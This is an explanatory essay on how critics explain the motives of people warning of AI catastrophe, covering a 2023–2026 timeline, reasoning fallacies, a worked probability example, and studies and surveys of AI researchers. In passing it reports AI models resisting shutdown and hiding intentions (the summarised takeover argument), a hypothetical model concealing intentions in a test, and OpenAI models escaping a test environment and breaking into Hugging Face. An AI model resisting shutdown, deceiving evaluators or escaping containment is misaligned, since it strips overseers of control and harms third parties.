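# How critics explain the motives of people who warn of AI catastrophe

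## Who is called a doomer, and what the critics say

Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and company executives have said publicly that artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Philosophers use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Opponents call people who give these warnings "doomers", a usually hostile label that roughly means someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify slowing or stopping AI. A neutral term is "AI risk advocate", for anyone who argues publicly that AI poses an existential risk and calls for action.

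Critics have answered the advocates with arguments about AI and about the advocates themselves. They say the advocates are selling a product, are deluded, serve an ideology, or mean well but make things worse.

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) sets out the advocates' argument for fearing AI catastrophe. Engineers can in principle build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world, and they may do so fairly soon. Unless its makers align its goals with human values, the machine may end up with quite different goals and put those first. Almost any goal would give such a machine reason to resist being switched off, to gather resources, and to hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. Häggström grants that nobody has strictly proved the part about goals, but argues that nobody has produced a convincing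 plan for getting the goals right either.

Advocates differ widely on what should be done about it. At the mild end, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the access an employee would have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. His policy chief, Sarah Heck, went further and asked for a national law that would require tests of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Others have campaigned for licences. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a halt of at least six months in the training of the largest systems. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition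 on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Critics often use the word "doomer" both for advocates who want inspectors inside the companies and for those who want the work stopped, although the two groups disagree about most of AI policy.

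### From the 2023 letters to the autumn of 2026

- **22 March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published its pause letter. More than 1,100 people had signed within a week, Kahn (2023) reported, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count later passed 31,000.
- **30 May 2023.** In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading academics behind a single sentence. They called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".
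- **May 2024.** Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- **22 October 2025.** The Future of Life Institute launched the call to prohibit superintelligence. The signatories ran from the Trump ally Steve Bannon to Prince Harry, according to Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*.
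- **Late July 2026.** OpenAI models had just escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some 1,224 employees of AI companies then asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development deliberately, should that become necessary.
- **8 September 2026.** Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported.
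- **12 September 2026.** Amodei called for a slowdown across the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him, and so did Musk.
- **November 2026.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation and set out what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

Others had already made most of Coxon's points, but his posts drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres over the preceding months. He adds that a belief can spread because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

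The warnings spread widely enough that within about a week left-wing magazines, investors and the Pentagon had all attacked them, for largely different reasons.

### The people under the label

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, come closest to what most people mean by "doomer". They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's, and they want governments to stop it. They are also hard on other advocates. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints Soares's line-by-line complaint about the July 2026 letter. Soares says that experts are divided over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or at least 90%, and that a similar dispute about a bridge's safety would close it at once.

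Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and it is a large funder of AI safety work. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Many adherents later came to see AI as both a great hope and a great danger, and took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. EA donors have also funded independent organisations, including the Center for AI Safety. The movement therefore includes both people who work at AI companies and people whose job is to criticise them, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to categorise.

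Some of the people called doomers are academics. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and the world's most cited AI scientist, has signed most of the major statements. Their concern is more common in their field than the label implies. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In the same survey, 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. That is a much weaker demand than a pause, so these researchers should not all be counted as supporting one.

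Academics also dispute what people who warn of AI catastrophe are asking for. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) is the press release for the superintelligence statement. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures and says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

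The protest group PauseAI marches and lobbies for an international pause, and members of Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Staff who resign from AI companies, such as Leike and Coxon, know those companies from within and usually object to the race between them. Their resignations are also evidence about their sincerity, which bears on the charge of self-interest.

The company leaders are the hardest to classify, because they warn about AI while building it. Amodei defends building it by arguing that refusing would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while a careful company can make rivals compete on safety. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that slowing down makes sense now. He says his warnings have drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism"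 and regulatory capture (when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own benefit). Advocates also use the word "doomerism" against each other. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, tells readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

### The critics

Investors object mainly to what regulation would do to the market. After Amodei's September essay, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and to concentrate economic and technological power with Anthropic. Scientists who favour open source share this worry, including many who have no investments to protect. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or change the models. They cannot recall the parameters or monitor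 their use after release, so a rule that made developers responsible for every later use would in practice forbid release. The best-known scientist in this camp is Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and long led AI research at Meta. He also rejects the argument that AI could cause extinction.

Scholars of AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as biased policing software, surveillance and badly paid data work. Many regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Meredith Whittaker, quoted by Häggström, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Writers on the left combine this complaint with one about money. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling the world that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented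 investment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

Researchers can test the distraction complaint, at least roughly, and Häggström describes two early attempts. Grunewald looked at several proxies for attention and resources and found that AI ethics gained substantially in the rest of 2023 after that year's letters. Friedrich ran an experiment in which people gave more support to tackling the problems that AI ethicists work on after being exposed to AI safety concerns. Neither result settles the matter, because ChatGPT was new in 2023 and would have raised interest in every aspect of AI, and support expressed in an experiment may not lead to funding. Still, the evidence so far leans against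 the idea that attention to one danger must reduce attention to the other.

Some critics are former insiders, such as the philosopher Émile Torres, who once wrote in support of the movements that worry about existential risk. Torres later joined the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, formerly co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, in blaming a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL. Officials of the Trump administration, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, have attacked EA by name since September 2026. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting many of the accusations, though he concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings.

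These critics disagree about who gains from the warnings. Seymour believes they attract investment to the whole industry, while Palihapitiya thinks they benefit one company at its competitors' expense. According to Forlini, the administration worries that a slowdown would lower AI share prices. All three could be partly right, but anyone who repeats the accusations together should say which effect is larger.

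### Sincerity and effect

Both sides tend not to separate whether the advocate believes the warning from whether the advocacy does any good. Any combination of answers is possible, and the table gives an example of a complaint for each.

| | The advocacy helps | The advocacy fails to help, or does harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The advocate is sincere** | Soares, quoted by thezvi, on the employees' letter of July 2026: decent by the standards of 2024, but still "softpedaling" | Schneier and Sanders on people who warn of extinction: they "mean the words they use", but are making a "misguided bet" |
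| **The advocate is not sincere** | A complaint open to supporters of the 2023 pause letter: Musk signed so that his own AI company could catch up, but the pause was a good idea | Palihapitiya, quoted by Berkowitz, on Amodei's essay: a case for concentrating power with Anthropic |

The Musk example is an illustration, not a quotation from a particular critic, because people who think an advocate is dishonest seldom praise the results. Dishonesty and good results can still go together. Musk founded his company xAI in the year he signed, and a pause would have slowed its rivals whatever he believed. The economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" describes coalitions in which moralists and profiteers back the same rule. Palihapitiya's complaint is less clearly about sincerity than it looks. He did not write that Amodei disbelieves his own warning. Berkowitz summarises such critics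 as saying that the essay was as much about market position as safety, and a person can have both motives.

Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, accept that people who warn of AI catastrophe are serious, but object that the warnings may draw attention from more immediate harms and that many of the researchers who give them are pressing ahead with AI anyway. "Deluded altruism" is a harsher name for sincere but unhelpful advocacy. It means a sincere wish to help that rests on a false belief, so that acting on it fails to help or does harm.

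The false belief may be about the danger of AI or about the remedy. An advocate who is wrong about the danger wastes effort and may hold back useful technology. If the danger is real but the advocate is wrong about the remedy, the advocacy can backfire. Warnings might persuade investors that AI is worth building faster, or persuade legislators to create powers that a company or a government could later seize. Someone could share all of Yudkowsky's fears and still think he has brought the catastrophe closer, and proof of his sincerity would not answer that criticism.

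## When a speaker's motives matter, and how people misjudge them

Proof that an advocate was lying for money would not show that AI is safe. Concluding that it would is the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false solely by its source. *Arguments X*, a chapter of a logic textbook from IU Pressbooks, gives the examples of a reader who refuses to believe the Wall Street Journal on tax cuts because the paper always sides with Republicans, and a listener who refuses to believe National Public Radio on the same subject because of its liberal bias, though either outlet could be right.

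Philosophers call it a circumstantial ad hominem to dismiss a person's argument because that person has something to gain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies find that their factories' pollution is within the law. The studies may be sound even though they serve the industrialists' interests. An AI company that publishes research on the dangers of its own models is in a similar position, though critics think it profits from alarming the public, not from reassuring it as the industrialists do.

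In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to a related habit, assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how the error came about. He named it after an invented founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father make a point about triangles and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Lewis gives the example of a man who believes he has a large balance at the bank. Nobody can find out whether this is wishful thinking by studying the man's psychology. Somebody has to do the sum, and Lewis thinks it is worth asking what led the man astray only if the sum shows that he is wrong. Lewis also saw that both sides of a dispute can use the method. People who warn of AI catastrophe and people who deny the danger can each accuse the other of speaking for profit, but neither accusation helps anyone estimate the danger.

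### Argument, testimony and requests for power

Lewis's example is a little too convenient, because anyone can check a bank balance. Most people cannot check most of what they hear about AI, so they have to decide whom to believe.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company argues in a speech that almost any goal would give a very capable machine a reason to resist being switched off. She then reports that a model in her laboratory concealed its intentions during a test that no outsider has seen, and ends by asking for a law requiring a licence to train a large model. Her motives matter in different ways to the argument, the report and the request.

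A speaker's motives matter least to the argument about goals, which a listener can examine no matter who makes it. Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent, each of whom makes a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons. The listener sensibly gives the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the delinquent's 10%. But if both explain their reasoning in full, the listener can judge it directly, and knowing who is speaking adds very little. Motive can still affect what a speaker omits. Someone with an interest in the conclusion may say only true things but leave out the inconvenient ones, which is a good reason to look for the missing evidence but not to ignore the rest.

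The researcher's report about the unseen test is testimony, so the listener has to rely on her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that people may believe what others tell them unless something counts against it. Both agree that a listener should not believe testimony when there is unanswered evidence that it is probably false. A strong motive to mislead can be such evidence, so it is not a fallacy to ask what the researcher stands to gain from her story. The listener should also ask whether she is competent, since honest people can misread experiments.

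Asking for the licensing law means asking legislators to give a licensing office power. If they agree, the public will depend for years on how that office behaves, quite possibly under people who have never met the researcher. Her sincerity is therefore a weak safeguard, and the limits written into the law matter more.

### What a costly act reveals

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much a listener should infer about a person from her warning. Suppose the listener initially thinks an AI insider is equally likely to be sincere, meaning that she would warn because she believed the warning, or self-interested, meaning that she would say whatever benefited her most. Suppose also that 60% of sincere people in her position would warn the public, and that 50% of self-interested people would, because warnings attract attention and investment.

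If 60 of 100 sincere insiders and 50 of 100 self-interested ones speak up, then 60 of the 110 people who warn are sincere, or about 55%. The share among all insiders was 50%, so a listener who hears a warning has learned almost nothing about the speaker's motives.

Now suppose that speaking up means giving up a fortune. Thirty of the sincere people would still do it, but only five of the self-interested ones would, so about 86% of the 35 who speak up are sincere. The listener multiplies the starting odds that a speaker is sincere by the rate at which sincere people speak up divided by the rate at which self-interested people do. That ratio is 1.2 when the warning costs the speaker little and 6 when it costs a fortune.

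The size of a sacrifice can mislead, because its value as evidence depends on how much more likely sincere people are to make it than self-interested people. If giving up the fortune also brings fame or backing for a new company, perhaps 20 of the 100 self-interested people would do it, and the chance that someone who gives it up is sincere drops from 86% to 60%. The weight of actual resignations and forfeited equity therefore depends on what else the person gained. Failing to make the sacrifice is weaker evidence of self-interest. With the original numbers, 70 sincere and 95 self-interested insiders keep their money, so an insider who keeps hers has a 42% chance of being sincere.

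Sincere insiders can also be wrong. Suppose the listener starts by giving the danger a 50% chance of being real, whether or not the insider is sincere. Sincere insiders sometimes make mistakes, so they warn 80% of the time if the danger is real and 40% of the time if it is not, which averages to the 60% above. Self-interested insiders warn half the time either way. Sincere insiders give the costly warning 40% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it is not, while self-interested insiders still give it 5% of the time in both cases.

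| What the listener learns | Chance that she is sincere | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| She issues a warning | 55% | 59% |
| She gives up a fortune to issue it | 86% | 64% |
| She issues a warning and is certainly sincere | 100% | 67% |

The sacrifice should greatly change the listener's view of her but only slightly change their view of AI. Even if the listener were certain she was honest, the second figure would rise no higher than 67%, because in this example an honest insider's judgement is not strong enough evidence to raise it further. To persuade the listener further, she would have to offer evidence that others can check.

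Two listeners can reason correctly from the same act and still disagree about the speaker, because they started with different opinions of her. If she gives a warning that goes against her own interests, a hostile listener who thought there was a 10% chance she was sincere should rise to 40%, and a friendly one who began at 90% should rise to 98%.

### How opponents explain each other

People in a conflict seem to start out thinking their opponents are unlikely to have good motives. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked people on both sides of two conflicts how much each side was motivated by love for its own group and by hatred for the other. Each American rated one randomly assigned party, while Israelis and Palestinians rated both sides. The table gives average ratings, which are comparable only within a row.

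| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 American Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

People in all three samples thought their own side was motivated more by love than hate and their opponents more by hate than love, though Palestinians rated the two motives nearly equal for their own side. Waytz and colleagues' *Supporting Information* (2014) reports that, among the Americans, the pattern was the same for Democrats and Republicans.

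In one of the other two studies, a further sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence to hate rather than love were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less willing to vote for a peace deal (−0.15). Both correlations are weak, and the causation could run either way. In the last study, the experimenters tried to weaken the pattern by offering some of the 331 American participants money for judging the other party accurately. Participants rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89 without the money, but at 4.35 and 4.70 with it. People can evidently give a kinder account of their opponents when they have a reason to, although some may have guessed which answer the experimenters would pay for.

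Waytz and colleagues call the pattern a bias, by which they mean a tendency in people's answers, not an error. When two groups give opposite accounts of the same behaviour, at least one must be wrong, but the ratings cannot show which.

The pattern has held up in one later test. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found it among 635 American partisans in December 2018, among another 641 in 2019, and again when 500 of the second group answered the same questions three months later. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more negatively, but judged their own party's motives no differently. Hughes and Stewart did not register their plans in advance, and the finding about threat is a correlation.

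That finding may be the most relevant one, because both camps in the AI dispute feel threatened. AI risk advocates believe the companies may get everyone killed, and many open-source developers believe the advocates' rules would outlaw their work. If the result applies to them, the people who see the most at stake will judge the other camp's motives most harshly. But the experiments were about love and hate, while critics usually accuse AI risk advocates of greed and delusion, so the experiments only loosely match this dispute.

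### Doing good at a profit

Research on charity comes closer to the accusation of greed. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, ran four experiments on how people judge someone who does good and gains by it. In one, 162 adults read about a man who volunteered many hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that the workplace was a homeless shelter, others that it was a coffee shop. Although his motive was equally selfish in both stories, people rated him as less moral when he helped the homeless, giving him 4.75 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.62 when he worked at the coffee shop.

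The penalty carried over into decisions about money. Another 93 people imagined hiring a fundraiser who took a share of the proceeds. Those who imagined running a charity passed up about $173,000 on average to avoid him, and those who imagined running a corporation passed up about $59,000.

Newman and Cain explain the effect as a comparison. When a good deed has a selfish motive, people imagine the same deed done selflessly, and the real person falls short. Plain selfishness prompts no such comparison. To test this, they had 145 people read about a shop owner who wanted publicity. He scored 5.70 when he gave millions to charity and 6.34 when he spent the money on advertising, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other participants were also reminded that he could have done the opposite, and among them he scored higher for the donation (6.53) than for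 the advertising (5.49). The effect also disappeared in the first experiment among people who read both stories side by side. It seems to depend on judging one person alone, without considering the alternative.

In the fourth experiment, 206 people judged the clothing company Gap, which had pledged half the profits from certain products to fighting disease. Pointing out that Gap kept the other half lowered its morality score from 7.12 to 5.93, about the same as the 5.86 it got from people who had read nothing about the campaign. On this measure, the reminder erased the credit for the pledge but didn't leave Gap worse off than if it had run no campaign. But people who got the reminder liked Gap less than people who had read nothing about the campaign.

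In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) repeated the shop-owner experiment in a preregistered study of 501 Americans. The donor scored 5.28 and the advertiser 6.76, a larger effect than in the original, and the result again reversed after the reminder. Participants also thought the donor was more deceptive.

Hafenbrädl (2026) takes up that last point in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*. He proposes that people reserve praise and trust for good deeds that require a sacrifice, because only those deeds reveal a person's motives. Someone who seems to claim the praise without making a sacrifice looks like a cheat. If so, honesty about the gain should remove the penalty, and in his experiments it did. With 798 participants, the volunteer at the shelter again scored below the one at the coffee shop (4.63 against 5.33). When the man told the woman at the outset that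 he was only there to get a date, the scores were nearly equal (5.07 and 5.09). In another experiment, with 601 people, a resort owner who cleaned up a beach for his guests scored lower if he advertised the clean-up than if he kept quiet about it.

No study in either line of research asked about AI risk advocates, so applying the findings to them is an extrapolation. An executive who warns about AI while selling it looks rather like the shop owner who gives to charity for publicity. The public may judge that executive more harshly than a competitor who sells the same technology and never mentions a danger, even if the warning does some good. Saying openly how much money is at stake might soften the judgement. One large difference is that most of these stories stated outright that the motive was selfish, while people who judge a real executive have to guess.

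The harsh judgement may be reasonable. Newman and Cain suggest that people may value pure altruism because it predicts how someone will behave later. Future behaviour matters when an executive asks for a law that would give the company influence for years, but it has much less to do with whether the executive's argument about AI is correct.

### Andrew Ng on the psychology of doom

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter for Halloween 2024 in the newsletter The Batch, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, asks why people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction. Some of his answers concern money. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including open-source ones. Entrepreneurs have used the danger to interest investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a great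 deal. New regulations create customers for businesses that help others comply. Ng also mentions attention and the appeal of playing the saviour. He describes a slower process too, in which someone gets praise for a mild statement, becomes more alarmist, and then feels obliged to stay consistent.

Ng puts little weight on his own list. He writes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so in policy debates he typically sticks to what a decision would do, such as whether it would stifle open source. He still thinks that understanding motives helps him empathise with people and predict what they will do. He encourages people to state their own motives, and says that he is strongly in favour of the AI community and open source.

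This is close to Lewis's advice, though Ng does not follow it fully. In the letter, he treats extinction as science fiction from the start, without argument, so he explains people's psychology without first showing that they are wrong. He was blunter a year earlier, when SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as saying that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. He was at least accusing companies rather than named individuals, and his separate objection to licensing, that it would crush innovation, does not depend on the companies' motives.

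Ng's list is more useful as a set of hypotheses than as a verdict, because the motives on it predict different behavior. If warnings are mainly a way to raise money, they should be rare among people with nothing to sell. If praise drives advocates, they should grow more alarmed as their audience grows, even when the evidence about AI has not changed. That second prediction is hard to test while the models keep improving, since an advocate who simply followed the evidence might grow more alarmed too.

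Most of these motives have a counterpart among the critics. Companies that give away open-weight models benefit from light regulation, and so do investors such as Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups. Critics also win customers by reassuring them and get attention by mocking "doomers". A scientist who has called the danger absurd for ten years will find it as hard to change position as one who has spent ten years predicting catastrophe.

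People who say the danger from AI is small are also more believable when saying so could hurt their own interests. When an investor in AI companies says that AI is safe, a listener learns little about the investor's sincerity, because sincere and self-interested investors would both say it. A researcher who lives on grants for preventing AI catastrophe risks losing them by concluding that the danger is small. That makes the researcher more believable, although the listener would still need to look at the reasons.

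## The charge of self-interest

Anyone who calls the warnings insincere has to explain what the speaker gains from them. Critics have offered three explanations, often all at once, although each implies something different about who would give the warnings and what they would want.

The most common explanation is that talk of danger advertises the product. "Doomsaying is great marketing," according to an essay in Undark, a science magazine. When a company or scientist says that AI could end human existence, listeners who cannot judge the technology for themselves infer that it must be extraordinarily powerful. Businesses, universities and governments then buy it because they worry about falling behind. This works even if listeners don't believe AI will cause extinction, as long as they believe it is powerful.

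Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already does. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* lists discrimination, privacy and labour rights among the neglected subjects. An article in The Nation responded to the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 by comparing the threat from AI to Saddam Hussein's imaginary weapons of mass destruction. A company can benefit from the distraction even if it sells nothing extra, because legislators busy with superintelligence are not passing laws about biased hiring software.

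The remaining explanation is regulatory capture, in which frightened legislators write safety rules that only a few rich companies can afford to follow.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger talk advertises AI | Sellers warn more than other experts do, and more in public than in private | Experts with nothing to sell are as worried, or sellers play the danger down |
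| Extinction talk distracts from present harms | People care less about present harms after hearing about extinction | Concern about present harms holds steady or rises |
| Danger talk wins rules that shut out rivals | Leading companies ask for rules that hurt rivals more than themselves | Leading companies ask for rules that hurt themselves most |

Explaining the warnings as advertising is hard to reconcile with explaining them as attempts at regulatory capture. A company should make the danger sound impressive but remote if it wants customers, but close enough for legislators to act if it wants rules that protect its business. One speech might do both, but a critic who relies on both explanations should say which audience the speaker had in mind.

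Yann LeCun gave the advertising explanation in May 2026, when he told Axios not to listen to chief executives because their companies gain from "propping up the power of the products they sell", as Angelo reported in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (2026). LeCun was talking mainly about forecasts of job losses, and mentioned extinction only as something that frightens high school students. His accusation fits those forecasts better than it fits warnings that AI may kill everyone. Telling an employer that AI will soon do half of all entry-level office work is close to a sales pitch, because the employer pays the people who do that work.

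LeCun has a commercial interest too. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). The company is betting that language models like Anthropic's will never reason as well as people do, so it benefits when investors doubt those models. LeCun did at least apply his rule to himself when he wrote in April that people should listen to economists about AI's effects on jobs, not to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me".

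A month after Coxon resigned, Josh Marshall, who founded the news site Talking Points Memo, published *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* there. He finds it bizarre that the industry tells the public AI "is essential, inevitable and runs a significant chance of exterminating all of us", a combination many people take as proof of bad faith. Marshall goes on to discuss effective altruists, longtermists (who think protecting the far future is a leading moral priority) and rationalists (a community, formed largely around Yudkowsky's writing, that tries to reason more clearly). He observes that they are everywhere among both the people building AI and the people warning about it. If their ideas are the source of the warnings, the warnings are probably sincere, and Marshall's complaint differs from LeCun's.

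### Experts with nothing to sell

Alexander replied to all three explanations in October 2026 and called them "clearly false". He is an advocate himself and helped Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders had the same fears before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

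He relies mostly on one source for the views of outside experts, the 2024 survey in which over half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. It was the fourth in a series that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the earlier rounds had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents.

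Grace explains the survey method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with figures from the 2023 round, and says the other rounds were very similar. Her team writes to every author it can find from leading AI conferences and journals, and pays each respondent about $50. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong feelings about extinction would have no special reason to reply. Respondents give the probability that advanced AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their answers are therefore not odds of extinction alone, because they also cover futures in which everyone is alive but has permanently lost control.

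In 2023 the team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of this question, including one limited to the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% or 10% on every version. The share of people who answered at least 10% varied more, from 38% to 51% depending on the question, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Given that range, "over half" in 2024 is better read as "roughly half, on some wordings".

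The larger worry is that worried people may have been more likely to reply. In 2023 the team reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15%, according to AI Impacts. About half of the respondents, some 1,300, put the risk at 5% or more. If everyone who did not reply thought the risk was zero, the share of all contacted researchers who put it at 5% or more would be about 7%. That assumption is implausibly pessimistic, and Grace has evidence against a milder version of it. Among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%, so removing the people with a strong interest in the subject does not change the result.

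Alexander needs to show only that many experts who are not selling AI fear it, so the survey does not have to be representative. The 1,300 worried researchers would be enough even if the other 17,000 or so were calm, provided that most of the worried ones work outside AI companies. He describes the 2024 respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation.

His stronger claim, that outsiders are "just as concerned", requires comparing insiders with outsiders. Grace reports that industry and academic researchers both gave medians of at least 5% in 2023. This shows that both groups were concerned, but not that they were equally concerned. Also, few people in industry work at the companies whose leaders give the warnings.

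A rival survey suggests that the outsiders are much calmer. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers, most of them at universities, surveyed in June and July 2024. They criticise Grace's team for treating researchers as forecasters with special access to the future, and for asking about a catastrophe of the team's own choosing. When they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), lost jobs (7.1%) and hype about AI (5.1%). On a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

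O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate than Grace. They give it as 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the questionnaire. AI Impacts gives it as 4%, which is about the share of the 99,516 people invited whose answers were analyzed. The 3% figure also slightly understates how common the advocates' fears are, because the researchers who sorted the answers put worries about alignment and control in a separate category, with another 4%.

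Both surveys can be accurate. A researcher might give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. But someone who took a 10% chance of human extinction seriously would probably worry about it most, so many of the people who gave that answer in Grace's survey may not have taken it very seriously. "Just as concerned" is therefore too strong for the typical academic in 2024. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

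O'Donovan's result also counts against one form of the advertising explanation. The Undark essay is about AI scientists, who can use the danger to make their field look important whether or not they work for a company. If academics were doing this, one would expect more than 3% of them to mention extinction when answering an open-ended question.

Alexander also cites Hinton and Bengio, who both turned to public warnings in 2023. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until May of that year. He also notes that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them but is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. That is a fair reply to LeCun, but three people are too few to establish a pattern. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on alignment. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control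 "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

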